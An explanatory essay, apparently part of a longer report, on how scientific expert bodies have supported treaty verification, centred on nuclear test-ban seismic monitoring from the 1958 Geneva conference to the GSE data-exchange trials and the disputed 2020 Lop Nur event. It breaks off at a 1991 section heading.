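# How international scientific assessment bodies support treaty verification

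## What treaty verification needs from science

Treaty verification is the collection and analysis of evidence to judge whether the parties to a treaty keep their obligations. Before governments can verify compliance, they have to agree on what to measure, how well it can be measured and what result would count as a violation. For nuclear testing, nuclear materials, greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting gases and chemical weapons, much of that agreement came from scientific assessment bodies. These are standing or temporary groups of experts, with an international mandate, who judge the state of knowledge or of measurement methods for governments.

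Treaty verification needs scientific assessment bodies because when a sensor records a small tremor in a country that has promised not to test nuclear bombs, someone has to determine what it was. On 22 June 2020, for example, a seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up a faint signal from around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, roughly 720 kilometres away. The station, which Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies as PS23, belongs to a worldwide network that serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT). China has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

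In February 2026 the United States said that the tremor was a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put its magnitude at 2.75 and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China called the accusation groundless. Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from one station and could still have had a natural cause. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, was even more cautious. In a statement of 17 February (CTBTO, 2026), he said that the network had detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart, and that this data alone was not enough to assess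 their cause with confidence.

### Who does what

People discussing verification often confuse four tasks that treaties usually give to different bodies: assessing knowledge, collecting data, analysing the data and judging compliance.

Assessing knowledge means working out what science can establish in general, such as how the waves from an explosion differ from those of an earthquake, or how small an explosion a network of a given density can detect. A scientific assessment body does this work, and it can begin without suspicion of any particular country. The CTBT, whose text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), allows the conference of all parties to have such a body set up. This Scientific Advisory Board would consist of independent experts who serve in their individual capacity and advise on relevant science and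 technology.

States and the treaty organisation's own staff are responsible for collecting data. Staff who gather data or visit sites form an inspectorate. Under the CTBT, the states that host the monitoring stations own and operate them, while the organisation's technical secretariat supervises the network. States also watch one another with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The CTBT allows a party to use such information and forbids the others to interfere with its collection, though they may protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. Other governments often cannot check this evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether Washington had anything beyond the public seismic readings. Outsiders looked for a second line of evidence, but CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reported that the images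 neither supported nor disproved the American claim.

Scientists analyse recordings to locate and describe events. The CTBTO's International Data Centre does this for all members and must give them equal access to the raw and processed data, so that national institutes can repeat the analysis. The centre's role is limited to description, because the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* makes its products "without prejudice to final judgements" on the nature of any event and leaves those judgements to the states.

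Finally, judging compliance is a political and legal decision about whether a party has broken its obligations. The CTBT would give this decision to an Executive Council of 51 states, which could consult the countries involved, ask for a remedy within a set time and take the matter to the full conference. Decisions of substance would need a two-thirds majority. The council does not exist yet because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. By February 2026, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were running and analysts were at work in Vienna and elsewhere, but only individual governments could judge compliance, including those making or facing an accusation.

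On-site inspections also cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and one might not have settled this case. The Protocol limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres across in any direction. The coordinates the CTBTO published for its two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not have covered both points. Weak initial data would have left the inspectors unsure where to go.

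### What an assessment body can supply

Most basically, treaty verification needs science to define the banned activity in terms that can be measured. The CTBT prohibits any nuclear explosion. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains that the treaty's negotiators understood this to mean an explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, so a laboratory may blow up a little plutonium if it doesn't start such a reaction. Physicists can state that limit exactly, but a seismometer 700 kilometres away may not detect an explosion that crosses it, so negotiators also need an estimate of what a monitoring system can detect. Floyd puts the CTBT network's detection threshold at approximately 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

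Experts can also supply common methods and units. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes the rules for counting emissions in national greenhouse gas reports, so that a tonne in one country's report means the same as a tonne in another's.

Verification also needs technical tests, in which many countries try out a monitoring system before a treaty requires it. A group of seismic experts in Geneva ran worldwide exchanges of earthquake data years before a test ban treaty was ready to sign. Such trials carry little political risk for governments, because they have not yet taken on obligations that the results could show them breaking.

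Lastly, an assessment body can keep the methods up to date as technology changes. The CTBT already names satellite monitoring and electromagnetic pulse detection as candidates for later study. Adding a new technology to the network would take a formal amendment, though changing the number of stations would not. National laboratories do much of the underlying research. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* reports that on 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test, the kind it accuses China of conducting. An international body would have to examine results like these before other governments could rely on them.

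### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitoring system can fail in two ways. It can miss a banned explosion (a missed detection), or it can flag a country that has done nothing wrong (a false alarm). The false alarm rate is how often the second error happens.

Reducing missed explosions increases false alarms, and vice versa, because explosions and earthquakes can produce similar signals. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and tends to produce strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which tends to produce strong shear waves, in which the ground moves sideways. Analysts can therefore treat a high ratio of compressional to shear waves as a sign of an explosion, but some earthquakes have high ratios too. Liang reports that NORSAR made this point about the Lop Nur signal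 and added that the problem is worse when only one good station has recorded the event. If analysts lower the ratio at which they raise an alarm, they catch more explosions but also mistake more earthquakes for explosions, and raising it has the opposite effect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 1,000 small earthquakes a year and that a rule wrongly flags one in a hundred as nuclear tests, producing ten false alarms. If the country also conducts one secret test and the rule detects it, ten of the eleven alarms are still false, so a diplomat who acts on any one of them will probably make a false accusation. A stricter rule that flags one earthquake in a thousand would reduce the false alarms to about one a year, but it might also miss the test.

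Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. More stations help, and so do recordings of earlier explosions at the same site, which analysts can compare with a new signal. According to a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Liang, such recordings may let the network detect new explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. That is far below 500 tonnes, but identifying a signal's source is harder than detecting the signal, and the Lop Nur dispute is about the source.

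Readers easily mistake a failure to detect a test for proof that nothing happened. On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test explosion at the time in question. CSIS, which had searched geological databases and found no tremor at the site, took this as further confirmation. The statement of 17 February then described two small events. The two statements are compatible, because the network recorded the tremors but its analysts could not classify them. Still, the later statement reads like a finding about the limits of the network, while the earlier one reads like a finding about China.

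A detection threshold is the smallest prohibited activity that a monitoring system can detect with a stated probability. Floyd's statements give no probability for the 500 tonnes. Scientists can estimate the threshold, but they cannot say whether it is low enough. The CTBT requires its verification regime to be able to meet the treaty's "verification requirements" at entry into force, but it does not specify a yield that the system must detect. The Protocol allows for different answers, because any party may ask the data centre to apply that party's own screening criteria alongside the standard ones.

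Whether verification is adequate depends on what a government fears from tests that go undetected. Dando told NPR that the 2020 signal, if it was a nuclear test, would correspond to tens of tonnes of TNT, or to hundreds of tonnes and perhaps a kiloton if China had muffled the blast by firing the device in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang, drawing on a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, writes that decoupling would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock of the kind found at Lop Nur, compared with a record factor of 70 in a salt dome. A test that appeared to be 25 tonnes could therefore have a true yield of 500 to 1,000 tonnes. According to the same report, tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a country improve implosion designs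 and validate some that it had never tested.

Governments that accept the same technical estimate may still disagree about whether verification is adequate. One that worries only about large new warheads may find a detection threshold of 500 tonnes good enough, while one that worries about small battlefield weapons may not. Distrust also affects what governments consider adequate, and it did so even when the limit on tests was far higher. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recalls that the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate in the Reagan years amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Deciding what counts as adequate is therefore a political choice, which scientists inform by estimating how large a violation governments might miss and how often they would accuse an innocent party.

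### Assessment without regulation: the UN radiation committee

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) shows how far governments can separate scientific assessment from everything that follows it. It arose from an international dispute over whether fallout from atmospheric bomb tests was harming people's health (Herran 2013, *From unscare to UNSCEAR*). The General Assembly created it in 1955 by resolution 913 (X), and it began with experts from fifteen nations. Today 31 member states nominate its experts, and it reports to the Assembly on the sources, levels and effects of ionising radiation.

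UNSCEAR neither sets nor enforces standards. *Radiological protection revisited* describes the division of labour: UNSCEAR assesses exposures and risks, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) combines that science with ethical and practical considerations into a system of protection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is among the bodies that write the standards. A government can therefore dispute a dose limit with the people who wrote it without disputing the underlying risk estimate.

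According to the IAEA, UNSCEAR's first two substantive reports, of 1958 and 1962, laid the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. This comes from a partner organisation's anniversary tribute and should not be read as a claim that the reports brought about the treaty. The reports helped governments see why fallout mattered, but they did not have to settle how to catch violators, which verification requires.

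Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit the separation with preserving UNSCEAR's neutrality and trust in it through decades of geopolitical tension. The committee's long life is consistent with that, but its steady funding from the UN's regular budget or its narrow subject might explain it equally well. The same brief also describes drawbacks to the arrangement. UNSCEAR depends on other bodies to act on its findings, cannot take up economic questions or policy options, leaves most countries without a seat and can be slow to respond to new issues.

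### The choice of cases

The cases include failures because successful treaties alone cannot show what happens when scientific advice is sound but governments do not act on it. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War designed a control system for a nuclear test ban, but no government built it. Specialists have also done detailed studies of verification methods for biological weapons and for the dismantling of nuclear warheads, but no international verification system has followed for either.

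The selection of cases has another bias that is harder to correct. Most cases come from fields where the banned thing leaves a physical trace, such as a seismic wave, a radioactive particle or a gas in the air. Much of what an AI agreement might restrict is software, which people can copy and run without leaving a comparable trace. The older cases may apply better to AI activity that depends on large, visible equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons would meet severe political obstacles.

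## The 1958 Geneva experts and the test ban that could not be verified

In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how governments could police a ban on nuclear tests. After seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships. Less than five months later, the United States announced that the network would perform much worse than the experts had claimed. No government built it, and the 1963 treaty between the nuclear powers left underground tests legal.

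The conference followed a Soviet concession. Until June 1957 the USSR had argued that a test ban needed no international control, but that month it agreed to control posts on its territory. Britain had already suggested that technical experts study what control would require. When President Eisenhower pressed for the meeting in April 1958, he called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that the Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

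The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only three junior observers. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that nobody told the American experts how much risk of undetected tests their government would accept, or what standing their report would have.

### Detecting an explosion and identifying it

The experts soon agreed that a network could detect most tests in the air and at sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A test deep enough underground traps its debris, so only its seismic waves reach distant instruments.

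The experts had data from only one underground test. In September 1957 the United States had exploded Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, under Nevada. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had picked up the signal no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After an outcry from scientists, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that this recording contained numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's. A single signal at one station therefore proves little, so analysts have to find matching signals at other stations and work out which came from the same event.

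Monitors detect an event when they establish that something shook the ground at a certain time and place, and identify it when they establish whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* states that the American system then in operation could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear.

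In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward, so it should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at least some stations should record a downward movement. A clear downward first movement would therefore show that an event was an earthquake. Upward movements at every station would not prove an explosion, because the stations might all lie in directions where an earthquake pushes. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of any events that the method could not identify as earthquakes.

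### Three networks and a compromise

The number of posts depended on how small an explosion the network had to identify. The Soviet delegation, under Yevgeni Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to pick up the sound of tests in the air, with existing earthquake stations helping to detect underground tests. The Western scientists refused to rely on stations run by a possible violator, since a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts if five stations had to record the first motion clearly. Fedorov made plain that the USSR would not accept that many. Sir William Penney, who headed the British delegation, then presented a network designed around five kilotons, and the conference adopted a version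 of it.

| Design | Land posts | Underground capability, as Western scientists estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons, 90% at 20 kilotons |
| Brown and Latter's study | About 650 | Identifies 90% at 1 kiloton |
| Penney's network | 160–170, plus ships | Good chance of detecting 1 kiloton; identifies about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few as strong as 1 kiloton |

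Scoville adds in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officials, that 60 of the posts would be on islands. Posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in seismically quiet parts of the continents. Each would need about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be in the USSR.

The experts estimated that 20 to 100 events a year, each equivalent to an explosion of five kilotons or more, would remain unidentified. To investigate such an event, inspectors would search the area for fresh shafts, tunnels or signs of supply traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to reach radioactive rock. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted one after every unidentified event, while the Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.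 The agreed text said only that the control organisation "can send an inspection group".

Scoville believed afterward that the USSR did not intend to test in secret. It had accepted control posts on its territory, foreign observers on air-sampling flights there, and the principle of inspection. It had also pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton explosions, which would have been an odd request from a government planning to cheat. These concessions show that Moscow wanted an agreed report, but not how it would respond when inspectors asked to visit a particular place.

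Choosing five kilotons over one was a decision about acceptable risk. James Fisk, who led the American delegation, tried to find out whether Washington would accept Penney's network and got no answer. He suggested a report that described the strengths and weaknesses of all three designs, but Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended a single design. The scientists thus set a threshold that their governments had not yet discussed with each other, and diplomats started from the figure of 160 to 170 land posts.

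### From magnitude to yield

All these estimates required converting the yield of an explosion into the size of its seismic signal. Seismologists express the signal as a body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they measure from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit more means waves ten times as large. For underground explosions the relation takes the form

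mb = a + b log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the rock around the explosion and on the region the waves cross. For the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists in 1992 reported mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y).

A one-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of 4.45, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and a ten-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.2. If a tester decoupled the one-kiloton device in a large cavity and divided its apparent yield by the record factor of 70, Y would be 1/70, its logarithm would be about −1.85, and the magnitude would be 4.45 − 1.38, or about 3.1. With Liang's factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock, the magnitude would be about 3.5 to 3.2.

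In 1958 the Americans had no formula relating an explosion's yield to the strength of its seismic signal in Soviet rock. They relied on data from Nevada, where the same yield produces a weaker signal. Richards and Zavales compare the formula that American officials apparently used around 1960 with later ones.

| Relation | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate, about 1960: 3.9 + 0.67 log10(Y) | 3.9 | 4.4 | About 19 kilotons |
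| Nevada, reported 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y) | 3.9 | 4.5 | About 10 kilotons |
| Soviet site, reported 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | 4.45 | 5.0 | About 2.5 kilotons |

The differences in magnitude matter because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Seismologists who expected a five-kiloton Soviet test to register magnitude 4.4 had to treat every earthquake of that size as a possible test. At the site the Soviets later developed, such a test would have registered about 5.0, and many fewer earthquakes are that large.

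### How the agreement came apart in 1959

In October 1958, weeks after the experts went home, the United States fired a series of underground tests in Nevada called Hardtack II. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave useful seismic data. American analysts realised that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, and lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. They had averaged the readings of seven nearby stations, all of which gave unusually high values, and had left out three that recorded nothing. They also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise, instead of twice, for its direction to be readable.

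On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would reach its 90 per cent standard at about 20 kilotons instead of five. Later that month Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee to expect 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year equivalent to about five kilotons, at least 100 of them in the USSR and China. Richards and Zavales call this testimony "way off track", because by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the actual number for the two countries was about zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern count is about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's sensitivity and the signal that a given yield produces.

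The Soviet delegates refused for most of 1959 to discuss the new data. When a technical working group took it up in November, they made the legalistic objection that the Hardtack instruments were not the ones the experts had specified. Their more substantial objection was that the Americans had averaged in stations 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions. At those distances a layer of the mantle bends seismic waves away from the surface and makes an explosion look smaller. The American magnitudes were 4.4 for Logan and 4.8 for Blanca, while the Nevada relation of 1981 gives about 4.5 and 5.0. The gap is consistent with the Soviet objection, though other errors could have produced it.

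By then the Americans had also worked out the theory of decoupling. An ordinary underground test crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. The physicist Hans Bethe had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, asked colleagues to look for ways to evade one. They considered exploding bombs inside a container like an egg shell or one that expanded like a lung. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, Richard's brother, then showed that Bethe's calculation did not apply to a big enough hole, and estimated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

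Bethe, who supported a test ban, accepted the theory and helped to present it in Geneva. He later wrote that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists conceded the theory but denied that anyone had shown it worked in practice. British experiments with TNT gave it some support, and American chemical explosions in 1960 supported it too, though with a factor below 300. A White House panel under Lloyd Berkner had put the likely factor at about ten. The hole was also hard to build. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it.

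The working group ended in December 1959 without a joint conclusion, and the three delegations attached separate statements to its report. Both sides were under political constraints. The Soviet scientists apparently could not endorse anything that made control look harder than it had in 1958. Jacobson and Stein write that the Americans felt bound to be as conservative as possible because they expected to be unable to add anything after signing.

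### Twenty inspections or three

The United States tried to get around the dispute in February 1960 by proposing to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75. It also wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check roughly 30 per cent of unidentified events. In March the USSR accepted the magnitude limit, provided that all sides also suspended smaller tests, but did not say how many inspections it would allow. It saw inspections as an opportunity for spying and held that their number was a political matter. When the Kennedy administration took up the talks in 1961, the USSR was offering three a year.

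Both sides could cite an American test in December 1961. Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt, produced stronger signals than Logan, a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada, which suggested that tests in some places would be easier to detect than the Nevada tests had indicated. But seismologists misjudged Gnome's position. Under rules the USSR had proposed, inspectors could enter an area of 200 square kilometres around the estimated location, and Gnome lay outside it. Seismologists also calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres, when the true depth was about 350 metres, so Gnome would have counted as an earthquake under the same rules.

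In 1962, better earthquake counts led American scientists to reduce their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would go unidentified. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections, but Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The governments also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". American officials thought as few as seven in the USSR might be enough, and the Soviet government offered three. Those talks ended on 31 January 1963.

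The inspection quota that the two sides were arguing about affected the chance of visiting the site of a hidden test. If a year brought 12 unidentified earthquakes and one hidden test, inspectors who picked events at random would have a 23 per cent chance (3/13) of visiting the test site under a quota of three, and a 62 per cent chance (8/13) under a quota of eight. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they might also visit the right place and find nothing.

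In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, and American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text within two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It contains no verification provisions, because each party could watch the others with its own instruments. Fallout dropped sharply, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

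### The network that did get built

The dispute of 1959 greatly benefited seismology. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year for research and instruments, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The government provided the research money in full and, through a programme called Project Vela, set up the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, all recording in the same format. Its earthquake records helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

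The research also produced the identification method that the 1958 experts had lacked. First motion proved very unreliable, because seismic waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that seismologists cannot tell whether the ground first moved up or down. In the early 1960s, several seismologists noticed that earthquakes generate much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do. A nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands, for example, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had about 6.1. By comparing the two magnitudes, and ruling out events that were too deep or too far out to sea, seismologists could identify essentially all events above magnitude 4.5.

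Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, without the Geneva network, monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, which was magnitude 4. They estimate that with the network, governments could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, where seismic waves are about ten times smaller. Console (2025) repeats the finding in *The GSE Story*. On the formula for the Soviet site, a drop of one unit of magnitude corresponds to a yield about 20 times smaller. A one-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 70 would have been just large enough to monitor. Richards and Zavales based the estimate on a comparison of the design with other networks, and they assumed the posts would use methods of analysis that nobody had in 1958.

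### A scientific failure or a political one

There is a good case for blaming the science. The experts issued confident percentages from a single explosion and an identification method that did not work, and they barely considered deliberate evasion. When the numbers changed within months, opponents of a ban could say that the control system had never been sound, and the Soviet delegates could say that the Americans were changing the terms. The surface-wave method came too late to affect the negotiations. Had the experts known it in 1958, they might have needed far fewer inspections, the issue over which the talks broke down.

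Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the American participants, blame politics, concluding that whether states establish control is a question that is "preeminently political and diplomatic, not technical". The events of 1962 and 1963 support them. By then the technical problem was much smaller than it had looked in 1959, but the two governments still could not agree on a number of inspections between three and eight. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the governments had agreed. In March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200, and no seismic network of the time could have reassured a senator who believed that and distrusted Moscow.

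Politics better explains the final deadlock, but bad data did real damage in 1959, when both governments had stopped testing and had an agreed report. The damage was worse because they had no accepted way to correct that report. Jacobson and Stein doubt that any state would agree to 20 inspections a year if new measurements might raise the number to several hundred, and neither side wanted a panel of scientists to rewrite the terms. Governments did not set up a standing group of seismologists in Geneva until 1976.

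## The seismologists who designed the nuclear test-ban network

In 1976 governments gave seismologists another chance to design a monitoring network for a nuclear test ban, and this time the seismologists could try it out before anyone had to sign a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts met in Geneva for twenty years, though for most of that time nobody was negotiating a comprehensive ban. The group ran three worldwide monitoring trials, the last of which grew into the network that now serves the CTBT.

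### A standing group

After the partial test ban of 1963, seismologists still visited the disarmament conference in Geneva, but only for occasional meetings. In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. According to Console, an Italian member of the later group, they judged that explosions of 10 kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere and those below one kiloton were difficult to detect. They thought 50 to 100 good stations could monitor the world.

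After the meeting of July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such visits would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously under the conference, with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the group in March 1976, and the conference approved it on 22 July.

NORSAR's *Work of the Seismological Expert Group Established by the United Nations* (1978) describes the new body as a group of government-appointed experts. They were to report on international measures to detect and identify seismic events, to help monitor a comprehensive ban. They had to specify a network of existing and planned stations, the means of sending its data, and the centres that would process them. Governments did not ask the group how small an explosion the network should detect or how many inspections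 a treaty should allow, the two questions that had caused so much trouble after 1958.

Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country at the group's first session, in August 1976, but the Soviet Union and its other allies all sent experts to at least one of the next three. Both chairmen were Swedish, Ulf Ericsson until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a Canadian account then marked confidential, says that by the summer of 1977 the experts had agreed on first drafts of all the remaining chapters of their report. The experts delivered the finished report in March 1978.

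### Work without a treaty

A treaty looked possible in 1978 because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun talks on a comprehensive ban the year before. In August 1979, governments asked the group to keep developing measures for a future treaty and to prepare a trial of them. The talks lapsed in 1980, and governments did not start negotiating again until 1994, but the experts were still meeting under the 1979 mandate in 1991.

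Some delegations objected to this separation of science from politics. A progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986) describes the argument without naming the countries. One side considered the group's work "organically linked" with progress on a treaty and wanted the group to take account of the state of the negotiations. The other side replied that such matters lay outside the group's technical and scientific responsibilities. Despite this disagreement, the group agreed in 1987 to run a second test.

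The objection had some merit, because a government that did not want a ban could easily support seismology and point to it as a sign of good faith. But if the experts had waited for negotiations to begin, they would have entered the 1994 talks with an untested design, as their predecessors did in 1958.

### Turning signals into events

The 1978 design depended on what a telex line could carry. More than 50 observatories would measure every signal they recorded and send a few numbers for each, such as its arrival time, amplitude and period, over the network that the World Meteorological Organization ran for weather services. The group called these measurements Level I data. The recordings themselves, known as waveforms or Level II data, were far larger, so a country would request them only for events of particular interest.

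A data centre then had to work out which signals came from the same event. If the ground shakes at time t0, at depth h and at a distance di from station i, the first wave arrives there at

ti = t0 + T(di, h)

where T is the travel time, which seismologists know from tables. The centre looks for the latitude, longitude, depth and time that best fit the reported arrivals. With four unknowns it needs at least four arrival times, and more if it is to notice that one of them is wrong. An array, which is a cluster of seismometers spread over several kilometres, also measures the direction and apparent speed of the wave, so a centre that receives array data can manage with fewer stations.

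The depth of a seismic event is hard to determine from far away, because a deeper event that began slightly later produces nearly the same arrival times. Knowing the depth is valuable since nobody can place a bomb ten kilometres underground, and an event at that depth must therefore be an earthquake.

The group's three full tests used different arrangements of stations and centres.

| | GSETT-1, 1984 | GSETT-2, 1991 | GSETT-3, from 1995 |
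|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 after one year |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary after one year |
| Data | Level I | Level I and selected waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, and from auxiliary stations on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

### 1984: a quarter of the data lost

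Small trials in 1980 and 1981 had tested only the message network. GSETT-1 ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984 and tested most of the process, from the station to the published list of events. The group's account is the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). The experts adopted its main text by consensus but excluded several appendices of national findings from the consensus, so that a country could record its own experience without delaying the report.

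The Soviet Union offered data from a single station, at Obninsk, but ran one of the three centres. Staff there punched the messages onto paper tape and then fed them into a computer. The group had planned a fourth centre in Lima, but it never went into full operation, partly because the circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

*Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) describes the preparations at the Washington centre. Carl Romney was the seismologist whose estimates had alarmed the Senate in 1959. His team forwarded data from stations in countries such as Bolivia, Kenya and Pakistan, and used a program written in Sweden to match signals with events. It also had to decide how sensitive to make the automatic detector that searched the American recordings. The detector compared the average ground motion over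 two seconds with the average over a minute, and flagged a signal when the ratio passed a set level. After the team raised that level from 3 to 4 and filtered out more low-frequency noise, the detector produced far fewer spurious signals and missed no genuine ones among the events the team checked.

The message network caused the most trouble. About a quarter of the data that stations sent reached none of the three centres. On average, 89 per cent of the data from the northern hemisphere arrived, but only 44 per cent from the southern, where stations were already scarce. Over the 49 days of the main phase, the centres received less than one day's data from Bogotá. Nearly half of the messages that arrived had some irregularity, and staff spent hours correcting them by hand. One message arrived 24 times. The centres could ask for missing messages to be resent, but more than half of the replies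 that Stockholm received came too late to use.

The three centres also disagreed about which events had occurred. In the main phase Stockholm listed 761 events and Washington 757, while Moscow listed only 415. Fewer than half of Stockholm's events also appeared on Moscow's list. The centres had received different messages and used different rules. Moscow's program gave reliable positions only with more than eight or ten stations, whereas Stockholm accepted events recorded by three stations and Washington sometimes accepted two. In a real dispute, an accused government could have pointed to a list that omitted the event. During the last two weeks the centres compared drafts before publishing, and the share of Stockholm's events that Moscow also listed rose from 47 to 69 per cent.

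Identifying explosions was even further off. For up to three-quarters of events, the uncertainty in the depth was larger than the depth itself. Analysts in Stockholm could calculate a surface-wave magnitude for at most a fifth of the events above magnitude 4.5. They needed that magnitude to compare surface waves with body waves, the method that had transformed identification since the 1960s.

The experts called the test a success, which is fair if its purpose was to identify problems. They asked for digital recording at every station, direct links between centres and common criteria for accepting an event. They also wanted trials to confirm that all the centres would get the same results from the same data.

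### 1991: waveforms and four opinions

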